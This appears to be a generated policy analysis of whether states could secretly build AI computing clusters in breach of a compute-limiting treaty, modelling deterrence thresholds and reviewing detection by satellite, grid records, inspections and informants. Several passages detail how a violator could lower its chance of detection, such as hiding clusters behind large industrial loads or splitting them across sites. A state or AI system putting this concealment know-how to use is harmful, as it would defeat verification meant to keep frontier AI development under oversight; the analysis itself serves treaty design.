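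Ageing hardware would be especially hard to manage underwater. In Project Natick, Microsoft kept a sealed capsule of servers on the seabed off Orkney for two years, and fewer than 1% of the servers failed, about an eighth of the rate on land. But nobody could repair the failed servers until a ship brought the capsule up. Teague and colleagues note that such capsules stay down for three to five years, while a new generation of AI chips appears every 12 to 18 months. The owner of an underwater cluster would miss at least two generations before it could replace anything.

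An underwater cluster would also have to be far larger than any that exists. Microsoft's capsule drew 240 kilowatts, so a cluster of 100,000 H100e drawing 150 MW would need more than 600 such capsules. Submarine building is the closest existing industry, and Teague and colleagues count only 14 to 17 countries able to design and build full-sized submarines. None of those they name is a Gulf monarchy. They conclude that an underwater site makes sense only where "concealment, rather than efficiency, is the objective". A project already short of chips would be unwise to put them where it could neither repair nor replace them.

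### When a small cluster would be enough

This matters most if the covert project is racing a much larger rival. Critics of the argument from scale doubt that a violator would always need to win such a race.

A fairly small cluster can already complete a very large training run if its owner is patient. Parshall calculates that about 20,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in two years, assuming they ran nonstop and used 8-bit arithmetic, which is faster but less precise. That run would be twice the size of the largest runs of 2025 and would use about a thousandth of the world's chips. Even the low end of the AI Futures Project's range is ten times larger. If methods kept improving by 50% a year, the same result would need only about an eighth as much computing power after five years.

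A sudden breakthrough could shrink the requirement much faster. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A, one commenter expects researchers to find and publish a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Another thinks this unlikely because about 90% of progress in methods depends on large amounts of computing power. Nobody in the discussion offers evidence that would settle this. A third commenter notes that the American and Chinese governments could probably run covert projects with more chips and more knowledge than anyone else. The great powers would therefore be well placed to use an efficient method in secret if one appeared.

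Ordinary leaks from open research would also help a covert project, but only up to a point. In Gan's model, a country six months behind initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's discoveries, and it takes 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. The 81% follows from the model's assumptions and is not a measurement. The help fades as the gap closes and ends when the follower catches up, because nothing is left to copy. To get ahead, a covert project must make its own discoveries with its own chips. Under Plan A, it gains little by catching up, since everyone can lawfully use AI of that standard. It has to get ahead to gain an advantage, and its shortage of chips makes that harder.

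Gan also finds that catching up gets easier during a long pause. After two years, the follower needs only 5.7 months to reach the frozen frontier, because its computing power has kept growing. This is a danger mainly when a state can turn its whole declared stock of chips to secret research, because a hidden cluster with no new chips would not speed up in the same way.

The argument from scale is weakest under a treaty like MIRI's draft, because the treaty holds everyone else back and a covert project would have no larger rival to keep up with. One contributor to the debate over Plan A compares it with Plan S, a stricter alternative that would try to delay superintelligence for decades. In that comparison, a covert project with 100,000 chips would gain little strategic advantage under Plan A but might gain a real one under a version of Plan S in which governments had dismantled the chip industry.

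Under a strict treaty, chip supply would also no longer stop rich smaller states, because they would need far fewer chips to break it. The Gulf monarchies would struggle to obtain 100,000 H100e in secret, but 1,000 would be enough to break MIRI's cap within a month. Besides the two schemes that make up most of the total, Epoch AI's list of alleged smuggling cases includes much smaller ones of 1,600, 5,600 and 10,000 H100e. If private smugglers can move that many chips, a government with a trillion-dollar investment fund probably could too.

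## The case that the risk of being caught matters more than the expense

A government with both the money and the chips may still decide not to hide a cluster, because it fears what other countries would do if they found it. Sanctions, sabotage or war could hurt a great power far more than paying for the cluster would. On this view, a treaty deters the United States or China mainly because they might be caught, and the extra expense of hiding a cluster makes little difference to either.

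### A model of the decision to cheat

Suppose that cheating costs C, whatever happens afterwards. It brings a gain of G if nobody finds the cluster before it has served its purpose, and a loss of L if somebody does. The detection probability is p. On average, cheating pays when

(1 − p) × G − p × L − C > 0

The deterrence threshold, p*, is the detection probability at which the left-hand side is exactly zero:

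p* = (G − C) / (G + L)

A state should expect to lose by cheating if the probability of discovery is above the threshold. If the threshold is below zero, the state should expect to lose even with no chance of anyone finding the cluster.

The table gives two invented cases, in billions of dollars. The $13 billion cost is the earlier estimate for hiding 100,000 H100e, at a premium of 2.6. The $65 billion cost is five times as much, at a premium of about 13.

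| | Gain (G) | Loss (L) | Threshold if C = 13 | Threshold if C = 65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great power | 1,000 | 500 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Smaller state | 50 | 100 | 0.25 | −0.10 |

The fivefold rise in cost barely affects the great power. To deter it, inspectors would need a 62% chance of finding its cluster instead of 66%. The same rise deters the smaller state even if inspectors have no chance of finding its cluster, because it would pay $65 billion for a gain of at most $50 billion.

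The two cases differ only in what each state stands to gain or lose, because the formula does not include wealth. Each extra $1 billion of cost lowers the threshold by 1/(G + L). G + L is $1,500 billion for the great power and $150 billion for the smaller state, so cost has ten times the effect on the smaller state's threshold.

Different stakes would change these thresholds. If the rulers of a smaller state valued a secret AI at $1,000 billion and feared losing only $100 billion, their threshold would be 0.85 even at the higher cost. They would then be harder to deter than the great power, provided they could raise the money. If a great power expected to gain only $50 billion, perhaps because Plan A let everyone else advance faster than the great power's hidden cluster could, its threshold would be 0.07 at the lower cost and below zero at the higher one.

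With the original stakes, each percentage point of detection probability lowers the great power's expected gain from cheating by $15 billion, which is more than the whole cluster costs in the cheaper case. Penalties deter less per dollar than costs do, because the cheater pays the cost C every time but incurs the loss L only if someone finds the cluster. But penalties can be much larger. Expense alone would lower the great power's threshold to 0.5 only if the hidden cluster cost $250 billion, or 50 times the price of building it openly. Roughly doubling the loss, to $974 billion, would have the same effect.

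### Buying a lower chance of discovery

The table holds p fixed while the cost rises. That is unrealistic, because a state would spend much of the extra money on making the cluster harder to find. Let C₀ be the open price, x the amount spent on concealment, and p(x) the detection probability that results. The expected gain from cheating is

G − C₀ − x − p(x) × (G + L)

Spending another dollar on concealment is worthwhile as long as it cuts p by more than 1/(G + L). The great power in the example should keep spending until a further billion dollars would lower the risk by only a fifteenth of a percentage point. The smaller state should stop much earlier, when a further billion would still lower the risk by two-thirds of a point. States with more at stake therefore spend more on concealment.

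Suppose, again with invented figures, that other countries would have a 90% chance of finding a cluster of 100,000 H100e that nobody had tried to hide. Each $10 billion spent on concealment halves the part of that risk above 30%, and no amount of money can bring the risk below 30%.

| | Best spending on concealment | Total cost | Detection probability | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great power | $60 billion | $65 billion | 31% | 62% |
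| Smaller state | $26 billion | $31 billion | 40% | 12% |

The great power cheats, while the smaller state is deterred. Without concealment, the 90% risk of being caught would have deterred the great power as well. It pays a premium of 13 to escape that risk, so the high premium here is a sign that deterrence has failed. Treaty designers would be wrong to count a high premium and a high probability of detection as two separate deterrents, because a cheater pays the premium to reduce the chance of detection.

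Better inspections could raise the lowest chance of being caught that a state can achieve by spending more on concealment. If that minimum rose from 30% to 65%, no level of spending would make cheating worthwhile for this great power.

Some of the extra cost of hiding a data center does not help keep it secret. A smuggler's markup makes a cluster more expensive but no harder to find, and each deal adds another person who could report it. This part of the cost deters as any other expense would.

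### Deterring a state that wants to stay hidden

Cryptography offers a precedent for the idea that a modest chance of discovery can deter cheating. In "Security Against Covert Adversaries", Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell describe a cheater who breaks the rules only if the risk of being caught is worth taking. Cankaya, at MIRI, applies this to an AI agreement between rival states in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*. An openly hostile attacker can keep trying until something works, but a covert one loses the first time it is detected. Inspectors can deter cheating without making it impossible, as long as the probability of detection multiplied by what the cheater would lose if caught exceeds the expected gain. This is the model's condition without C, if the expected gain counts only the cases in which the cheater succeeds.

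Small risks add up under this approach. If other countries had a 20% chance of finding a hidden cluster each year, independently of the years before, they would have a 67% chance of finding it within five years, just above the great power's threshold. Four independent checks that each had a 30% chance of exposing a project would together have a 76% chance.

Adding checks helps less if a cheater can go around them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that a rational violator will choose the route on which it is least likely to be caught, so the whole regime's chance of detecting a violation is roughly that of its weakest part. Four checks on smuggled chips would do little to catch a state that had set aside its own chips before signing. This assumes that the route that is easiest to hide is also practical, which may not be true if it is slow or very expensive.

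Cankaya's own proposal covers data centers that inspectors already know about. Devices on the network record what the chips do, and inspectors later examine a random sample of the records. The rule about deterrence also applies to a hidden cluster, but inspectors can't use this cheap method to satisfy it because they can't sample records from a site that nobody has declared.

Finding an undeclared site depends more on intelligence work and informants. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests copying the American financial regulator's whistleblower programme, which pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the money it collects in sanctions and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. It also suggests sting operations against researchers willing to join a covert project. If each extra percentage point in the chance of detection is worth $15 billion in deterrence, even very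 large rewards would be cheap by comparison.

Evidence of cheating also has to convince other governments. Cankaya points out that an anomaly in the records could come from a deliberate violation, a software fault or a cosmic ray, and that a cheater who can blame a malfunction has less to fear. Treating every fault as a violation would soon destroy the agreement. If other countries had an 80% chance of noticing the great power's cluster, but were sure enough to act in only three-quarters of those cases, the chance of punishment would be 60%, which is below the threshold in both of the original cases. Cankaya therefore wants the parties to agree in advance on a procedure for requiring more and more disclosure until they can establish either an error or bad faith.

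### The threat behind the inspections

In *Preventing covert ASI development in countries within our agreement* (2025), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) answers the objection that states would cheat on MIRI's draft treaty on artificial superintelligence (ASI), of which he is the lead author. He accepts that some chips would escape monitoring and guesses that they would have the computing power of 10,000 to 500,000 H100 chips. The treaty would rely on stopping covert projects from succeeding (deterrence by denial) and on punishing the states behind them (deterrence by punishment).

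Denial lowers the chance that a cheater gets G. If a hidden cluster had only an even chance of producing anything useful, the great power's expected gain would fall from $1,000 billion to $500 billion and its threshold from 0.66 to 0.49. Scher proposes denying covert projects researchers as well as chips. By Scher's gut estimate, removing the 500 most important researchers from frontier work would slow progress in algorithms to about a third of its current rate, and inspectors could plausibly keep track of 500 people. Limits on chips would slow research less. Scher cites early evidence that researchers developed about two-thirds of recent innovations with less computing power than 16 H100s provide, and the draft treaty would leave clusters of that size unmonitored.

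Punishment would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could end with the destruction of a violator's AI infrastructure. Scher expects that leaders would make that threat and mean it if they believed superintelligence would probably kill everyone. They would also keep demanding more invasive inspections until they were satisfied, which Scher calls "verification at gunpoint". A suspected state would have to prove its innocence, so both the probability of being caught (p) and the loss if caught (L) would rise.

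All of this assumes that other governments would punish a violation. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that leaders might be unwilling to commit to military force, which would leave too little deterrence. But it also argues that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI development would probably be worried enough to punish other states for theirs. Neither argument gives a value for L, and Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at detection, leaving open what response would deter a violation. Past secret weapons programmes offer some evidence of what states have suffered when caught.

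A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A considers the version of Plan S in which governments have dismantled the chip industry. The commenter thinks it over 70% likely that espionage would expose a covert project in that world, and very likely that other countries would then bomb it. In the commenter's view, both great powers would know this and would not attempt one.

In the model, a 70% chance of being caught narrowly deters the great power. If the expected loss were $250 billion instead of $500 billion, the threshold for deterrence would rise to 79% and the great power would gain by cheating. The 70% figure is one person's guess, and it applies to governments that have already shown they are serious by wrecking their own chip industries.

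The same commenter argues that G would be low in such a world. A covert project that built a smarter AI would still need factories, robots and more chips to turn it into power, and other countries would probably notice the construction. Under Plan A the robots and chips would already exist, so a secret AI could use them sooner.

### Why the risk of discovery might not deter

Another participant in the discussion objects that, with two players, each can always gain power over the other by secretly developing AI beyond the agreed limit, so each has a reason to defect.

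Gan's model of a pause supports the premise. Both countries do better by pausing together than by racing, because they run less risk of catastrophe and save on development costs, yet each still has an incentive to advance in secret. In Gan's example, a detection probability of about 32% is enough to deter a breakout. That is about half the threshold for the great power in the table, which shows how much such numbers depend on assumed payoffs. It also provides little protection, because a government that miscalculated and cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time.

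Cheating also has to be discovered early enough for the other country to respond. In Gan's game, that country responds by restarting development, which takes time. The longer the pause lasts, the faster a cheater can catch up and the less time its rival has to react. To keep deterring cheating, the parties would have to pay for more monitoring, until it cost more than the agreement is worth to them. With Gan's illustrative numbers, this happens after 18.9 months, when the response time has shrunk to just under seven months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start.

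Critics also doubt that any realistic penalty could match the gain from cheating. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson argues that Plan A would let computing power and banned software techniques pile up unused, and that a single project that secretly used them to set off an intelligence explosion could reach superintelligence within a week and take a decisive lead. If a government believed that, its G might be many times $1,000 billion. With L still at $500 billion and C at $13 billion, a G of $10,000 billion would put the threshold at 0.95.

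The true gain may be smaller. According to *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a state with a decisive advantage would have to be able to keep the harm from a retaliatory attack below a disastrous level, which requires several demanding technical conditions to hold at once. A nuclear-armed rival would make that difficult. The paper also says that foreign governments are still likely to be extremely worried about powerful AI, and leaders' decisions to cheat depend on how much they believe they would gain. Their fear could also raise L, since they would punish a rival's attempt more severely. If both G and L were $10,000 billion, the threshold would be 0.5.

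Leaders can also misjudge the risk of being caught. One proposal would have rivals deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage, which assumes that states can observe one another's progress. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that reliable observation is harder than the proposal's supporters admit. A government that shared this doubt might conclude that it could get away with cheating.

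Suppose the great power's leaders believed they had a 50% chance of discovery when the true figure was 75%. If hiding the data center cost $13 billion, they would expect to gain $237 billion by cheating, when they should expect to lose $138 billion. Inspectors would probably catch them, but the treaty would have failed to stop the attempt. A government that overestimated the inspectors would comply even if the true chance of discovery were too low to deter it. Inspectors therefore need a reputation for finding hidden data centers, and they can build one only by revealing some of what they can do.

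The nuclear proliferation model in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) shows how much the risk of being caught could matter. It assumes that two or three more states might secretly pursue the bomb if AI helped weapons programmes more than it helped detection. In the middle scenario, these extra states raise the ten-year risk score from 0.26 to 0.36, and a crash programme of investment in detection lowers it to 0.13. Because the model assumes how the extra states respond, these figures illustrate the effect of deterrence but are not evidence for it.

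### Whether fear of AI removes the motive

The commenter who expects espionage to work also makes the more basic argument that the American and Chinese governments would have the political will for a strict agreement only if they were afraid of AI, and that they would then probably not want a covert project even if they could hide it.

The model can represent fear as a chance that the secret project itself ends in catastrophe. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) similarly describes a state weighing a better chance of winning the race against the added risk of catastrophe. Suppose the great power would lose $10,000 billion in a catastrophe. If it put the chance at 5%, its expected gain from an undetected project would fall from $1,000 billion to $450 billion, and its threshold would fall from 0.66 to 0.46. If it put the chance above about 9%,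 it would not cheat even with no risk of discovery.

This calculation includes only the cheater's own losses. Scher and Thiergart observe that the benefits of a violation go to the developer, while the catastrophic risks fall on all of humanity. A government could therefore find a project worthwhile for itself even if it thought the project was far too dangerous for the world.

The participant who raised the two-player problem thinks fear would only change where the parties set the limit. If they believed AI was very dangerous, they would agree on a lower cap, but each would still have a reason to go slightly over it. This is a good argument about small violations. Under MIRI's draft, a state could exceed the cap many times over without going beyond what companies have already done, and leaders terrified of superintelligence might not be afraid of that. But they would also gain less from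 it, so a modest chance of detection might be enough to stop them. The commenter replies that countries sometimes honour their commitments even when cheating would benefit them, which may be true but is a different reason to comply than fear.

It is also uncertain whether both governments would fear a secret project. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* reports that a larger share of influential people in China than in the United States appear to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Such doubt reduces the fear of a secret project, but it also reduces the expected gain from one. The American National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026) gives a more hostile account of Chinese motives, arguing that China knows it is behind in foundation models and hardware and gains by slowing everyone else down while it speeds up. A government with that aim would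 sign a treaty intending to break it, and only detection and punishment could hold it back.

Fear of superintelligence would matter most if detection became impossible, which might happen if both governments had a method efficient enough to run superintelligence on very little hardware. The agreement would then hold only if both were convinced enough of the danger to refuse to run it unilaterally. A participant in the Plan A discussion considers this possible but "a significantly higher bar" than agreeing to the treaty.

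## How likely a hidden cluster is to be found, by size and by country

In the examples above, a chance of discovery over 60% deterred a great power, but nobody has measured the real chance. No treaty exists for a state to cheat on, and a well-hidden cluster leaves no public record. The evidence therefore comes from searches for data centers that nobody was hiding, from electricity companies that hunt for illegal users, and from estimates of how many buildings inspectors would have to visit. In all of this evidence, size affects the chance of discovery most. Differences between countries matter mainly for mid-sized clusters, because 100,000 H100e are hard to hide anywhere and 100 H100e are easy to hide almost anywhere.

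### Finding sites that nobody is hiding

Epoch AI, a small nonprofit, runs the largest public search. In November 2025, it listed 13 American sites holding about 15% of the world's AI computing power. By December 3, 2026, its database covered an estimated 46%, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, though the true share could be anywhere from 30% to 79%. Epoch AI's *Data Centers* counts 96 sites, which average nearly 160 MW of IT power. Epoch AI expanded its coverage mostly by using commercially available images and public documents.

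Epoch AI's analysts distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse by looking for cooling units with large fans, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. They estimate a site's power from the number and size of the fans, then check the result against permits and company statements. In the two cases where they later learned the true cooling capacity, their estimates were almost exactly right.

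They seldom search without a lead, however. They first learned of Amazon's data centers in Mississippi from *The New York Times*, then searched satellite images of the county and recognised buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. They found other sites by chance while looking for one of Meta's in Ohio. Some buildings also show little sign of what is inside. Amazon's standard design has no obvious cooling fans outside and can still hold tens of thousands of AI chips, although Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power in the same space.

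The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* tests the method on two known sites. At Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, the developer Khazna announced a 100 MW data center in October 2024, but images from May 2024 showed two fenced construction yards. In April 2025 Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete, but an image taken 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations. The steel was only nearing completion in August.

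The second site is xAI's Colossus in Memphis, where the company had permits for 15 gas turbines. A flight commissioned to check found 35. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October 2025 showed 12. An analyst estimated the capacity of a new substation by comparing its size with a neighbouring one's, and came within a few megawatts of the utility's figure.

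Both cases show that outsiders can catch a company in a false statement about a site they already know, but finding an unknown site is harder. The author, a trained imagery analyst, judges satellite images "not well suited for identifying data centers from scratch" because the buildings can look too generic. Smaller data centers may occupy existing buildings and show none of the usual features.

Outsiders can measure a Chinese site too. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images and company disclosures to put Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100e and 170 MW of IT power. But Huawei and the other owners in the database operate their sites openly. Epoch AI's 46% is therefore a poor guide to p for a covert project, whose owner would publish nothing and try to remove the features that analysts look for.

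The figure could also understate the chance of detection, because intelligence agencies have better instruments than Epoch AI and can intercept communications. Even commercial satellites are improving. HotSat-2, launched in March 2026, takes heat images at 3.5 metres per pixel, which the Federation of American Scientists expects to be sharp enough to show useful features of a building.

### Where the search fails as sites shrink

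The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from its scientific advisers, lists detectability among the reasons to build an agreement around computing power, because large clusters are easier to monitor than data or algorithms. That is true, but it doesn't mean large clusters are easy to monitor. Koopmanschap and Barten ask the more useful question of how small a site can become before each detection method stops working. The table gives their ratings for three physical methods.

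| Method | Is the owner hiding the site? | 100,000 H100e | 10,000 H100e | 1,000 H100e | 100 H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | No | Works | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Satellite images | Yes | Partly works | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Aircraft and drones | No | Works | Works | Partly works | Fails |
| Aircraft and drones | Yes | Partly works | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Electricity records | No | Works | Partly works | Partly works | Fails |
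| Electricity records | Yes | Partly works | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Cooling explains most of the pattern. A site with 10,000 H100e gives off about 10 MW of heat from a building of perhaps 2,000 square metres, so it needs cooling towers or large chillers that normally serve much bigger buildings. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. At 1,000 H100e, the cooling equipment looks like what sits on a hospital or a supermarket. At 100 H100e, the cluster fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

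The evidence for the 10 MW threshold is thin, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge. It comes from a single open-source test they report, in which a program sorted satellite images into data centers and other buildings. The program caught every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten add that smaller sites might be detectable with more effort. Parshall also writes that satellites readily detect facilities above about 10 MW, but cites Koopmanschap and Barten, so this is not independent confirmation.

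Their ratings for hidden sites rest on reasoning about each method, since nobody has run a comparable test on a site whose owner was trying to deceive the searchers. They consider a site of 100,000 H100e difficult to hide but can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* similarly predicts that sites combining an unusual location with strong secrecy would be hard to find with outside methods.

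Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably hide any single group of 5,000 chips, which would draw about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes. They would rather track chips than search for buildings, partly for this reason and partly because most data centers don't run AI, which accounted for less than a fifth of the industry's power consumption in 2024.

The amount of computing power that can be hidden in a site of a given size also grows as chips improve. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the work a chip does per watt increases by a factor of 1.6 a year. At that rate, a 10 MW site built with the newest chips in five years would have roughly ten times the computing power of a 10 MW site today. A covert project that could get no new chips after the treaty began would not benefit, so controlling new chips also helps keep satellites useful.

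### Looking for the power instead of the building

A cluster too small for satellites to spot still needs electricity day and night. Parshall asks whether American grid records could reveal even 16 H100s, the largest cluster that MIRI's draft treaty would leave unmonitored. With cooling, this cluster draws about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 households.

Parshall combines a federal survey of commercial buildings with two collections of load profiles, one measured and one modelled. About 943,000 of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States use more than 25 kilowatts on average, so the amount of power narrows the search but is not enough to identify a cluster. The daily pattern of use is more revealing. Most businesses close at night and have a load factor (average demand divided by peak demand) of around 0.5, while an AI cluster running around the clock has one close to 1.

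Of the 796 buildings in the measured sample that average more than 50 kilowatts, only 6 had a typical monthly load factor above 0.9. The nationally representative model had effectively none. A cluster running constantly on its own meter would therefore stand out, and running it half the time to look normal would halve its output.

Electricity companies already look for hidden power use. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year. Parshall estimates that there were about 4,000 sites at the peak, each drawing 20 to 40 kilowatts. The utility, BC Hydro, compared the power entering each part of its network with the power recorded on customers' meters, and cut the theft by more than 80%. Sacramento's utility flagged homes that averaged only 3.8 kilowatts.

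The growers had no government protecting them, though, and BC Hydro wanted to find them. Parshall's method assumes honest grid data and leaves out sites that generate their own power. It would work well for the American government if a private company were hiding a cluster in Ohio. It works against a great power only if that state hands over reliable records or lets foreigners install meters, and Koopmanschap and Barten note that a state can refuse to share utility data.

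Even honest records don't show a cluster separately from a much larger user on the same meter, so someone would have to go inside the site to find it. Parshall assumes that the extra load would go unnoticed only if the host used at least five times as much power as the cluster. For 20,000 H100s, which draw about 32 MW, about fifty industrial sites in the United States are large enough, all of them in heavily documented industries such as steel and oil refining. About half of these sites generate their own power.

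### How many sites inspectors would have to visit

Fifty is a manageable number. Suppose one of N possible sites is hiding a cluster and inspectors visit n of them at random. Their chance of finding it is n / N, so a 95% chance takes 48 visits out of 50. If h of the sites are hiding something and inspectors need to find only one, the chance is approximately

P = 1 − (1 − n/N)^h

Finding any one of 100 hidden sites among 10,000 candidates takes about 300 visits. These estimates assume that an inspector who enters the right building recognises the cluster. The last column of the table instead assumes that the inspector has only an even chance of recognising it on each visit, independently of earlier visits.

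| Candidate sites | Hidden sites | Visits for a 95% chance | Visits if inspectors miss half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 48 | 220 |
| 633 | 1 | 602 | 2,800 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 9,500 | 44,000 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 300 | 590 |

*More than Meets the AI* (Hanso 2025) reports that China had 633 large and very large data centers in 2023. If inspectors made 20 random visits a year to those sites, they would have a 3% chance of finding a single hidden cluster each year. An intelligence report that narrowed the list to ten buildings would help them more than hundreds of random visits.

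Parshall applies the same reasoning to a covert training run spread over many small sites. The estimates below give the number of visits needed each year for a 95% chance of finding at least one site within two years. The estimates are higher if small clusters can hide behind much larger users, because there are then more places to look.

| Size of the secret run | Visits a year, main estimate | Visits a year, worst case for inspectors |
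|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | 270 | 800 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2,600 | 6,700 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 24,000 | 40,000 |

For comparison, OSHA, the American workplace safety agency, makes about 30,000 inspections a year. A national government could therefore make enough visits to search for all but the smallest of these runs. Larger runs take fewer visits to find because they need more sites, and inspectors only have to discover one.

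A very low cap is harder to enforce by random inspection. On Parshall's assumptions, two clusters of 16 H100s could reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP within two years. A cluster of that size could be in any of 235,000 places, so inspectors would need about 90,000 visits a year to have a 95% chance of finding one of the two. Random inspection therefore can't enforce the cap at its exact level, though a state that exceeded it only slightly would also gain little.

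Splitting a larger cluster carries a risk because it gives other countries more sites to find. Suppose they have a 70% chance of finding 100,000 chips at a single site. If the owner divides the chips among 20 sites of 5,000 and each has a 6% chance of being found, the chance that at least one is found is still about 70%. At 10% each, it rises to 88%. These figures assume that the sites' chances of being found are independent. Finding one site need not expose the others, but MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) argues that it might, because inspectors could find evidence there that links it to the rest of the network.

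### The people who know

Every covert project also needs people, and any of them could expose it. MIRI expects that training a frontier model on clusters small enough to escape registration would take tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one. It thinks nobody could guarantee that everyone involved would keep quiet and that every site would stay hidden from foreign intelligence agencies.

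That number depends on proposed limits on both memory and chips. Parshall also gets about 34,000 sites for a run of 10^27 FLOP if the violator obeys the memory limit at each site, but only about 1,300 if it does not. A government already breaking the treaty has no obvious reason to obey the memory limit, so 1,300 is the safer figure to plan around.

Even a compact project would employ a fair number of people. Parshall estimates that 130 small sites would need at least one or two full-time technicians to keep them running. At the same ratio of technicians to chips, 100,000 chips would need roughly 50 to 100 technicians, or fewer if all the chips were in one place. The project would also need electricians, guards, researchers and officials to pay them.

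The more people a project involves, the more likely it is to be exposed. In a simple model, each person has a 0.1% chance a year of exposing the project, whether by defecting, talking carelessly or spying for another country. A project of 100 people then has a 10% chance of exposure each year, one of 500 has 39%, and one of 1,000 has 63%. The 0.1% rate is invented, and at a tenth of it the project of 500 would have only a 5% chance. Scher and Thiergart judge that whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to be effective and have strong precedent, but they offer no rate that could replace the invented one.

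The chance that a cluster is found also grows over time. If the chance is q each year, it is 1 − (1 − q)^t over t years, so 30% a year becomes 51% over two years, 66% over three and 83% over five.

Compounding an average yearly chance of discovery overstates the chance of eventual discovery if some sites are much better hidden than others. Suppose half of all hidden clusters have a 60% yearly chance of discovery and the other half have none. The average chance in the first year is still 30%, but the chance over two years is 42%, and over five years it is just under 50%, because the better-hidden half are never found. A government that finds nothing can't tell whether there is no cluster or its methods don't work on that particular site.

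A hidden cluster is also easier to find during construction than after it is finished. The Federation of American Scientists finds images more useful for following construction than for watching a finished site, where little changes except the cars outside. Teague and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about clusters on the seabed. A working cluster there would produce little detectable heat at the surface, but laying its power cable would require one of perhaps 20 to 30 suitable ships in the world, and commercial ships broadcast their positions.

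A cluster of 1,000 H100e needs only 23 days to break MIRI's cap, so other countries may have hardly any chances left to find it. At a yearly detection rate of 30%, they would have a 2% chance of finding it during the run itself.

### Which countries are easier to search

China and the United States cover nearly the same area, so they differ more in heavy industry than in territory. China makes over half of the world's steel, about a dozen times as much as the United States. If China also had ten times as many industrial sites large enough to mask a 30 MW cluster, inspectors would have to visit 475 of 500 sites there, compared with 48 of 50 in the United States.

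A cluster should also be harder to find in a country with a larger power system, because it uses a smaller share of the electricity. A cluster drawing 150 MW uses about 1.3 terawatt-hours a year. That is about 0.01% of the roughly 10,000 terawatt-hours China generates annually, compared with about 0.03% of generation in the United States and 0.8% in the United Arab Emirates.

China has one disadvantage because its own chips use more power for the same computing. Horinger gets about 480 H100e from each megawatt of IT power, while SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 gets about 1,180. At those rates, 100,000 H100e of Huawei chips would draw 210 MW, compared with 85 MW for recent American ones. A covert Chinese project would have to use China's scarce foreign chips or build a site with more than twice the power and cooling, which would give searchers more to notice.

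American sites are better documented. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how Epoch AI's team searches building permits and other local records, although state and local laws differ in what they make public. Reporters and residents provide more information, as in Memphis. The Federation of American Scientists names China, Saudi Arabia and the Emirates as less transparent countries, where satellite images matter more because other sources are scarcer.

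This gap would narrow for a covert project run by the American government, which would not apply for a county permit and could use a military base where campaigners could not charter a flight overhead. The two countries would still differ in whom an objector could tell. An American could approach a newspaper or a member of Congress, at the risk of prison if the work was classified. A Chinese employee has no free press or independent legislature and would have to contact a foreign government.

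China has shown that it can make such contact very dangerous. *The New York Times* reported in 2017 that China had killed or imprisoned around twenty of the CIA's informants between 2010 and 2012. American counterintelligence has also had serious failures. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers, widely believed to be Chinese, had stolen background-check records on more than 20 million people. Such records would help a foreign intelligence service work out whom to approach.

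A hidden cluster would probably be easier to find in the United States than in China, mainly because Americans have more ways to speak out. The difference may be smaller than it looks, because although China would be searching a more open country, it has fewer spy satellites and a narrower network of allies than the United States. Neither country could easily be forced to admit inspectors, since both have nuclear weapons and a veto in the UN Security Council. Either could also close its airspace and withhold its grid data.

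A smaller state has fewer places to hide a large cluster and less power to refuse a visit. Two great powers would also be watching it, and they might share what they found. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests using the records of companies that supply specialised data center components. A great power could buy many of those parts from its own firms, but most smaller states would have to import them, leaving records abroad. Judging by the Ajman case, even a country with little transparency can't easily hide a 100 MW construction project from above. Informants would be harder to find in North Korea, but the country has so little electricity that a load of that size would be conspicuous.

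These disadvantages largely disappear for a small cluster. A site of 1,000 H100e draws about 1 MW, and a large hospital in any of these countries may draw as much.

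## What past secret weapons programmes show about cost, detection and punishment

There is no AI treaty yet for governments to break, but several governments have built secret weapons at great expense, often in breach of agreements they had signed. Their record is a rough test of the claims that cost stops smaller states from cheating and that fear of discovery stops great powers.

The cases below are an imperfect match for AI. None involves China, and the only one involving the United States is a project that broke no treaty. The Soviet Union and Russia therefore serve as proxies for today's great powers, which they resemble in having nuclear weapons and a veto in the UN Security Council. Most of the costs and several of the start dates are estimates.

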